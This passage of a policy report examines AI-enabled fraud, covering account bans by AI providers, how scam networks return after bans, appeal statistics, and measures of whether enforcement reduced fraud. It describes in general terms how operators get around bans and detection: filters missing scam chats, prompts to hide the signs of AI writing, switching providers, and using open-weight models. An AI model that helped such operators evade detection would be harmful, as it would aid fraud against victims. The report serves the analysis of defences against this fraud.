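The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger. But the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models.

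Three widely used safety filters detected none of the romance-scam conversations. The filters checked only the text, whereas a provider can also see payment details, login patterns and linked accounts. This result supports OpenAI's decision to look at behaviour across accounts.

### What operators do after a ban

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scam centres very often respond to disruption by trying to restart and changing some of their behaviour. One network told ChatGPT to remove long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp banned its investment groups, another network told targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

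In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator regained access within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. This is the clearest evidence of how quickly a banned user can return, since none of the fraud cases shows the timing. The operator was probably more skilled than most scammers, but scammers can buy similar help. Google describes services that register accounts automatically and switch between them, so a customer may hardly notice when a provider closes one.

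An operator can also switch to another company's AI. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence campaign whose operators OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi also appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, which had refused to help plan it.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot ban people from using it, because they can run it without an account. Helen's operator already used one to clone the newsreader's voice, so the French company's ban would not affect his phone calls. He could probably use another for messages, since translation and flattery do not require the most capable model. Managers in the interviews told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That fear might discourage them from using a Chinese company's chatbot, but they could run a model on their own computers without sending their conversations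 to anybody.

### A simple model of repeated bans

The value of a ban depends largely on how quickly the provider detects the group and how quickly the group returns. Suppose that detection takes D days, return takes R days, and the cycle then repeats. The group has no access for this share of the time:

R ÷ (D + R)

If an AI company takes 30 days to detect and ban a group, and the group takes three days to return, the group is without AI for 3 days in every 33, or 9 per cent of the time. If the company takes five days and the group takes ten, the share is 67 per cent.

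The effect on the fraud is smaller, because the staff can keep working without AI. Suppose AI raises their output from 100 units a day to 140. Bans then cut average output by 3 per cent, to about 136, in the slow-detection case and by 19 per cent, to about 113, in the fast-detection case. The last column below shows a more automated group, whose output AI raises from 100 to 400. All the figures are invented.

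| Days to detect | Days to return | Time without AI | Cut in output if AI adds 40% | Cut if AI quadruples output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| 30 | 10 | 25% | 7% | 19% |
| 5 | 3 | 38% | 11% | 28% |
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 19% | 50% |

If AI had raised output by 40 per cent, even a permanent ban would cut it by only 29 per cent, because the staff would still produce their original 100 units. A ban would cut the more automated group's output by 75 per cent. Bans could therefore become more useful as scams depend more on AI, provided the operators cannot get AI elsewhere.

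If the 40 per cent group has a substitute that supplies three-quarters of the benefit, the cuts shrink to less than 1 per cent and about 5 per cent. A group with spare accounts may lose no time. It could also learn from repeated bans how to avoid detection, which would increase D.

The model leaves out some ways a ban sets the group back, such as having to buy new accounts and losing its saved prompts. No provider appears to publish how long it takes to detect scam networks and how long they take to return, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to reality.

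### Bans and state enforcement compared

Interrupting a fraud is only one of the things that victims need from enforcement.

| Function | What a ban can do | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the fraud | Remove an AI tool quickly, perhaps for days | Arrest organisers and seize equipment, usually more slowly |
| Identify the people | Link accounts; sometimes find names in prompts or payment records | Compel records, search buildings, question suspects |
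| Detain suspects | Nothing | Arrest and imprison them, if it can reach them |
| Recover money | Pass on any bank or wallet details in the logs | Freeze, seize and return money |
| Deter others | Impose a small cost that a group can expect to face repeatedly | Impose a severe penalty that few offenders expect |
| Protect victims | Pass on the names of victims and possible captives | Warn victims, free captives, support witnesses |

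The only clear advantage of a ban over state enforcement is that it can interrupt a scam faster. The provider's records may be more useful than the ban for identifying scammers and recovering money. For example, the transfer screenshots that the Poipet scammers demanded could show where the money went if anyone uploaded them to ChatGPT. A bank or police force would still have to stop the payment.

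States have less of an advantage over AI companies in deterrence, because they catch so few people. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05 per cent of perpetrators are caught. Yet some workers in a Myanmar scam centre asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online fraud, so they were evidently thinking about the possibility of arrest. A banned account is unlikely to worry an organiser in the same way, particularly if it is cheap to replace.

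Providers could do more to protect victims. The dating agency's reports listed the people it was about to ask for a final payment, and police who received such a list in time could call them. These calls would probably be worthwhile, since most of the cryptocurrency investors the FBI contacted in 2025 did not know they were being scammed. OpenAI does not mention warning the Indonesian victims.

A ban might also hurt captive workers. Gressel and colleagues report that managers threaten workers with violence for missing quotas, and a worker who suddenly loses a translation tool may miss their quota. The company should still cut off the scam, but it has reason to first alert police who could rescue the workers.

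### The case for bans

A realistic comparison sets bans against the enforcement that victims actually get. In Helen's case, Canadian police might take years to make an arrest, or never make one. The French company could ban the account within hours of identifying it, without having to prove the operator's name or guilt in court.

Bans also reach people whom police cannot. A company can remove users in Cambodia, Myanmar and China with a single decision, whether or not there is an extradition treaty. Even a short interruption can help if it comes while a victim is deciding whether to send more money.

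The leads a ban produces may be its most valuable result. A provider may hold drafts of the scammers' lies, staff lists and victims' names in one place, while a police force would have to assemble them from several countries. Companies can also act on each other's leads. WhatsApp's tip led OpenAI to the Poipet accounts, and OpenAI's findings could help another company remove profiles or stop payments.

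Bans by AI companies are not a substitute for arrests, but they are worth using where arrests are unlikely, especially if the provider preserves its records first.

### The case against relying on them

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones. A separate Anthropic study covers 832 of the accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, chosen because the company had enough detail about them. Published cases are therefore poor evidence of how common AI-enabled fraud is, or how much of it the companies catch.

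Commercial interests may also affect which cases a company investigates. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese campaigns against data centres and US technology policy, and a related network that spread false claims about OpenAI. It contains no fraud cases. The findings may be sound, but a police force would not normally choose its cases, investigate attacks on itself and publish its conclusions.

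A company also cannot compel anyone to answer questions or hand over a computer. It may have no legal duty to investigate, so it could shrink its fraud team whenever it needs to save money.

Wrongful bans are also a problem, because many people paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT to ask whether they are scams. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud, although the estimate excludes scams OpenAI has missed. If Helen pasted in the adviser's messages, an inaccurate classifier might flag her as the person who wrote them.

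Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how often it reverses a ban. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows a steep rise in bans since the previous six months, when Anthropic reported 1.45 million. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) supplies the earliest row:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
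| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic does not say how many involved fraud. Networks of fake accounts probably explain some of the increase.

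Anthropic reversed about 0.4 per cent of its bans in the first half of 2026, but only 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed, so this figure does not measure how many bans were mistaken. Many of those who did not appeal presumably ran disposable accounts, but some may have been honest people who gave up. The rise in the success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became better at correcting them.

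A banned user appeals to the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic has an appeal form, but the user must log in to reach it. A European user may not be able to turn to an outside dispute body, because Anthropic says the Digital Services Act covers only some features of Claude.ai, so the only alternative may be a lawsuit.

Users whom Anthropic has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete their accounts. This is fair to someone banned by mistake, who might otherwise lose years of work. But a fraudster could delete an account to destroy evidence, unless Anthropic has kept a copy for safety or legal reasons.

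### Would identity checks help?

A provider could require an identity document before opening an account. Honest users would need to provide one only once, while a banned group would need a new identity for each new account. In the model, this requirement would increase R, and it could also give police a name.

The interviews suggest that organised criminals could afford to buy new identities after a ban. Scam workers often set up social media and dating profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. The Indonesian dating agency appeared to take in thousands of dollars a day, so buying a new identity every day would barely affect its profits. The name on the account would then lead police to whoever had sold or lost the identity document.

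Criminals can avoid document checks altogether by using stolen credentials. Anthropic describes hackers who used a company's stolen API key, the credential that lets software call a model, for about three weeks. A document check would have confirmed that the account belonged to a real company, and a ban would have cut off the victim of the theft.

Universal checks would also exclude people without suitable documents and discourage others from asking about illness, abuse or politics. It seems better to reserve them for riskier activity, such as an API customer running thousands of conversations under different names. The dating-app studio might still have passed, but it would have had to explain its business.

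### Should companies have to report fraud?

A company can also close a criminal's account and tell nobody. A reporting duty would address this weakness, but recent US measures do not create one for fraud. A House bill from June 2026 would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but these laws concern the safety of the most powerful models, not ordinary scams by customers.

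The reporting of child-abuse material is a working precedent. US law requires online services to report apparent cases to a national clearing house, and Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Software produced 84 per cent of them by matching uploaded files against known illegal images. No equivalent matching exists for fraud, because the same message may be part of a scam in one conversation and harmless in another.

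The threshold for reporting bans to police would therefore have to be high. If Anthropic had reported every ban in the same period, police would have received about 63,000 reports a day, most of them probably useless. A more practical rule would require a report only when trained staff had confirmed a fraud network and found signs of identifiable victims or captive workers. The company would then preserve the logs and send the account details to a designated police unit, within any legal limits on disclosing prompts.

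If such a duty covers only what a company happens to find, the company can avoid reporting by looking less carefully. Regulators could respond by auditing the company's detection work. They would also need to protect honest users, perhaps by requiring human review before a report and a way to correct mistakes afterwards.

If the French company sent evidence of captive workers straight to local police in Cambodia, the evidence might reach an officer paid by the compound's owners. The company would do better to report to French police, who could contact Canadian investigators and decide which Cambodian officials to trust.

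## Measuring whether enforcement reduced fraud

If the French company's records led to raids and arrests in Cambodia, governments would probably announce how many people they had detained and how much money they had frozen. Those numbers measure what the police did, not whether people like Helen lost less money afterwards.

Counts of arrests, removals and seizures measure activity, and they can rise either because police have become more effective or because there is more fraud to find. This weakness applies to the removal totals that platforms publish and to the 276 arrests in the Dubai operation.

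### Operation First Light

Operation First Light 2026 targeted scams that exploit a victim's trust and ran from 15 January to 30 April in 97 countries and territories. INTERPOL, which coordinated the operation, reported 5,811 arrests and $293 million in intercepted assets. Police also blocked 31,014 bank accounts and identified more than 142,000 victims.

INTERPOL's announcement does not mention AI. In the most elaborate impersonation case it describes, scammers in Eswatini used uniforms, signs, and a replica police station to pose as Brazil's Federal Police on video calls.

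Dividing the money intercepted by the number of arrests gives about $50,000 per arrest. That average doesn't measure deterrence, because it would be the same whether other scammers quit out of fear or replaced the ones arrested. The two totals may also involve different people, since police can freeze an account without catching its owner.

One large seizure can also change the average. Thai police found that a 20-year-old suspect's crypto wallet had processed more than $122.5 million in ten months. If police had intercepted an additional $122.5 million, the average would have risen to about $71,500 with no additional arrests.

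The intercepted money is also small compared with the losses. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimated worldwide losses of $442 billion for 2025, or about $128 billion over a period as long as the operation. First Light intercepted 0.2 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because the estimate is for the previous year and covers scams of every kind in every country, and some of the intercepted money may have come from frauds committed long before January.

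The loss figure for Singapore is firmer but covers a much smaller area. Residents and businesses there reported losing S$410.6 million ($323 million) to scams in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026). That is more than the operation intercepted across 97 countries in three and a half months. Over a period of that length, Singapore's losses would be about $189 million. Neither comparison gives a failure rate, because police in these countries also recover money outside the operation.

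### Better measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per person | Money lost in a period, divided by the adult population | Many victims never report; a few huge losses can dominate |
| Share recovered | Money returned to victims, divided by what they lost | Police may pick the cases with the best chances |
| Time until return | Days from closure until the same group is operating again | A renamed group can look like a new one |
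| Organisers convicted | Convictions of people who directed the fraud or kept the profits | Trials take years; prosecutors may call a junior manager a boss |
| Movement | Change in fraud in other places and by other methods | Fraud there may already have been growing |

No single measure is enough to show whether enforcement reduced fraud. In Singapore, total scam losses fell by about 18 per cent in 2025, to S$913.1 million, and there were fewer victims. But the median loss per case rose by 18 per cent, from S$1,389 to S$1,644, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). Total losses fell again in the first half of 2026, but online shopping scams and impersonation on social media increased (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026), so some scammers may have changed methods.

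### What followed the raids in Myanmar

Raids in Myanmar in early 2025 freed more than 7,000 scam workers. C4ADS, a US research group, later examined satellite images of 21 compounds in Myawaddy, near the Thai border, and found construction or expansion since January at 14 of them, according to PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*. Construction had resumed at several sites within weeks of the releases, according to an AFP investigation in PTV News' *Myanmar scam centers booming despite crackdown, using Musk's Starlink*.

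Late in 2025 the Myanmar military raided two of the largest scam compounds, KK Park and Shwe Kokko. A map in ISP-Myanmar's *Kyar Phyant Scam Continues Their Operations* (2026) shows that by 12 January 2026 many operations had moved to nearby villages, especially in territory held by two militias. The Centre for Information Resilience's *How Myanmar's scam compounds work* describes recruitment and operations shifting towards Cambodia and rural Myanmar.

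Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell (2026) report in *Scam centres growing 'exponentially' despite Myanmar crackdown* that some newer sites use generators, satellite internet and portable walls, so operators can pack them up quickly. An investigator told them that KK Park was still operating. An analyst who had studied images of the damage there had earlier told the Associated Press that nobody could restart at the same scale on that site.

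Satellite images are strong evidence of relocation but weak evidence about the amount of fraud. They show buildings but not how many people work in them, and a dozen jungle camps may hold fewer workers than KK Park, which once had up to 25,000.

### What followed the raids in Cambodia

Cambodia began its largest crackdown on online scam compounds in July 2025. In August 2026 the government said it had shut more than 700 compounds and was holding more than 3,400 suspects for trial (CNA, *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds*, 2026). It also claimed that none remained (ABC News, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds*, 2026).

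Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) examined the first ten months. Its researchers visited 75 of the 86 compounds they had identified and interviewed 73 survivors. They found evidence that the authorities had entered only 24 of the 86. Abuses continued afterwards at three or more of those 24. Managers moved workers at least four times to avoid police, once from Chrey Thum across the country to a site near Poipet.

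Amnesty's press release, *Cambodia* (2026), overstates this evidence when it says the crackdown appears to have bypassed more than 70 per cent of the compounds. The full report acknowledges that police may have entered sites without leaving evidence its researchers could find. The research also stopped in April, so it cannot disprove what the government claimed in August.

Later reporting casts doubt on that claim. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that Telegram channels were still advertising scam jobs in Cambodia in the autumn. Other groups had left the country. In October, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen over romance scams run from a rented hotel, with equipment and data brought from Cambodia. An anti-scam investigator told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000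 to start.

Relocation can even raise arrest figures. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for alleged cybercrime in the first months of 2026, and officials and researchers attributed the increase to syndicates arriving from Cambodia and Myanmar. First Light's results include hundreds of arrests at Sri Lankan scam centres in the same period. Some of those arrests may therefore involve syndicates that earlier raids failed to shut down.

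Cambodia also has a poor record of convicting organisers. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) found hardly any arrests of the powerful people the United States has linked to the scams.

### South Korea's falling losses

South Korea has the most encouraging loss figures. From October 2025 to July 2026, victims lost 632.4 billion won to voice phishing, in which callers typically pose as officials or bank staff. That was 43 per cent less than in the same months a year earlier, according to Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026). The figures do not separate calls that used AI from those that did not.

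The government credits prevention for the broader decline. Since November 2025, phone companies have been able to block a suspect number within ten minutes, instead of two or three days. Since December, phones have also used AI to warn people during suspicious calls. The police separately reported a 32 per cent fall in losses from newer types of phishing run from Southeast Asia. They said this fall began after a mass repatriation from Cambodia, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police*.

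The timing suggests that neither the blocking nor the warnings started the overall decline in voice phishing. Losses rose until September and began to fall in October, according to Digital Today's *Voice phishing incidents losses fall for fourth straight month*. But the two measures may have deepened the decline. Losses were down 22 per cent over the first four months, and by July they were 75 per cent below the previous July.

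A joint Korean-Cambodian police team cannot have started the decline either, because it began work only in December. It detained 289 suspects in its first year, according to The Korea Times' *Joint team of Korean, Cambodian police apprehends 289 scam suspects* (2026). Reports of Koreans kidnapped or held in scam cases fell from 477 before the team's launch to 33 in the year after, which is a valuable result regardless of how fraud losses changed.

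The fall in losses may have other causes. Police also moved 1,907 riot officers to frontline work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Strict Action Against Livelihood Crimes*. The previous year had been unusually bad, so losses might have fallen somewhat anyway. Scammers do not seem to have just switched to newer methods. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Action* reported that losses from newer scams, including romance scams, fell by 32.5 per cent between April and May 2026, though a change over one month is weak evidence.

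### Closures of DDoS-for-hire services

The best studies of police action against an online crime market concern DDoS attacks rather than fraud. A DDoS attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month. Researchers can count many of the attacks with honeypots, decoy computers that attackers try to use, so the counts do not depend on victims' reports.

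Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of domain seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 US authorities seized 13 more domains. The researchers compared the number of weekly attacks with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year, using four sets of records over two years.

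The first wave reduced attacks in all four. The last two columns convert the study's regression results into percentages:

| Source of records | Weekly attacks before and after | Estimated fall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| Netscout, the attack type booters mostly use | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
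| Booters' own published totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

The fall lasted six weeks at most, and the second wave had no clear effect on attacks.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back. The replacement sites for the first wave attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks still recovered, probably because new booters took their customers.

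Even the six-week effect may be an overestimate. The researchers tried different start and end dates for the effect and kept those that fitted the data well. Attacks also tend to decline around Christmas, and two of the four sets of records show a significant drop the previous December, when there was no comparable wave of seizures.

An earlier operation, the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018, had a similarly brief effect, with attacks falling for only a few weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one booter's replacement site was among the world's million most popular within three days. Its owner had registered the new domain in June, six months before the seizure.

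Warnings worked better, though temporarily. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

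### How far these results apply to fraud

The speed of recovery is probably the result that applies best to other cases, especially rented phishing kits such as Lighthouse, which also sell a cheap service through replaceable websites. A scam compound takes longer to replace than a domain, but its managers, workers and scripts can move, as the relocations show.

The warnings probably transfer less well. Many booter customers are young and believe the service is legal, but the head of a scam centre knows that fraud is a crime and earns far more from it. A warning might still discourage someone thinking of renting out a bank account.

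Fraud also responds more slowly. A victim befriended before a raid may keep paying for months if another scam worker takes over the conversation, so a six-week interruption might barely show in monthly losses. Researchers have no tool like a honeypot for counting frauds worldwide, so they rely mainly on victims' reports.

### A test for AI-enabled fraud

To test whether an operation reduced fraud, researchers need a comparison group of potential victims whom it does not affect, and they can use language to define one. Suppose police, platforms and AI providers plan a joint operation against networks that defraud people mainly in French. Researchers could compare fraud in the French-speaking regions of Canada, Belgium and Switzerland with fraud in regions of the same country where most people speak another language, since national laws and measures such as number blocking apply to both. The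 same design could test the effect of a large wave of AI account bans.

For a baseline, researchers would collect monthly loss figures for the two years before the operation, to allow for seasonal changes and check that losses in the regions had followed similar trends. They should publish their method and dates in advance, so that they cannot choose the most flattering period afterwards.

The main outcome should be losses per adult to all impersonation fraud, whether or not it used AI, dated by when the victim paid. An operation that only pushed scammers from cloned voices back to human ones would not have helped their victims. Researchers should also report results with very large losses capped, because one case like Arup's could dominate the results.

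To estimate the share of complaints that involve AI, investigators could examine a random sample of 400 a month and classify AI use in each as confirmed, alleged, not apparent or impossible to determine. If they confirmed AI use in 20 per cent of the sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

Researchers should measure losses for at least a year, with an early check at six weeks because the booter market had recovered by then. They should then wait another six months for late reports, since many victims of investment fraud do not yet know they have been defrauded.

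Fraud counts need to be corrected for changes in reporting and detection, because a publicity campaign could make more victims come forward and better software could find more fraud. Five large South Korean banks confirmed 8,760 voice-phishing transactions in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). Their systems also flagged 40 per cent more transactions as suspicious, so the increase could reflect more fraud, better detection or both.

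Researchers could survey random samples of adults before and after the operation, asking how much they had lost and whether they had reported it. Dividing reported losses by the share that people report gives an estimate of all losses. These figures are invented:

| Regions | Reported loss per adult, before and after | Share of losses reported, before and after | Estimated loss per adult, before and after |
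|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking | $10.00 to $9.00 | 20% to 25% | $50 to $36 |
| Other | $10.00 to $9.90 | 20% to 22% | $50 to $45 |

After the operation, reported losses are 9 per cent lower in the French-speaking regions than in the others. Once the researchers correct for reporting, the difference is 20 per cent.

The survey would have to be large. If 3 per cent of adults had lost money, a sample of 10,000 would include about 300 victims. The margin of error for the share of victims who reported the fraud would be roughly five percentage points, as large as the change in the French-speaking regions. Halving that margin would take a sample of about 40,000.

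AI translation makes it easier for a French-language network to start defrauding English speakers after an enforcement operation. If it did, losses in the English-speaking comparison regions would rise, and the operation would look more successful than it was. Researchers should therefore also check whether total losses across the targeted and comparison regions fell, and compare that total with losses from a crime that needs no conversation, such as the theft of card details.
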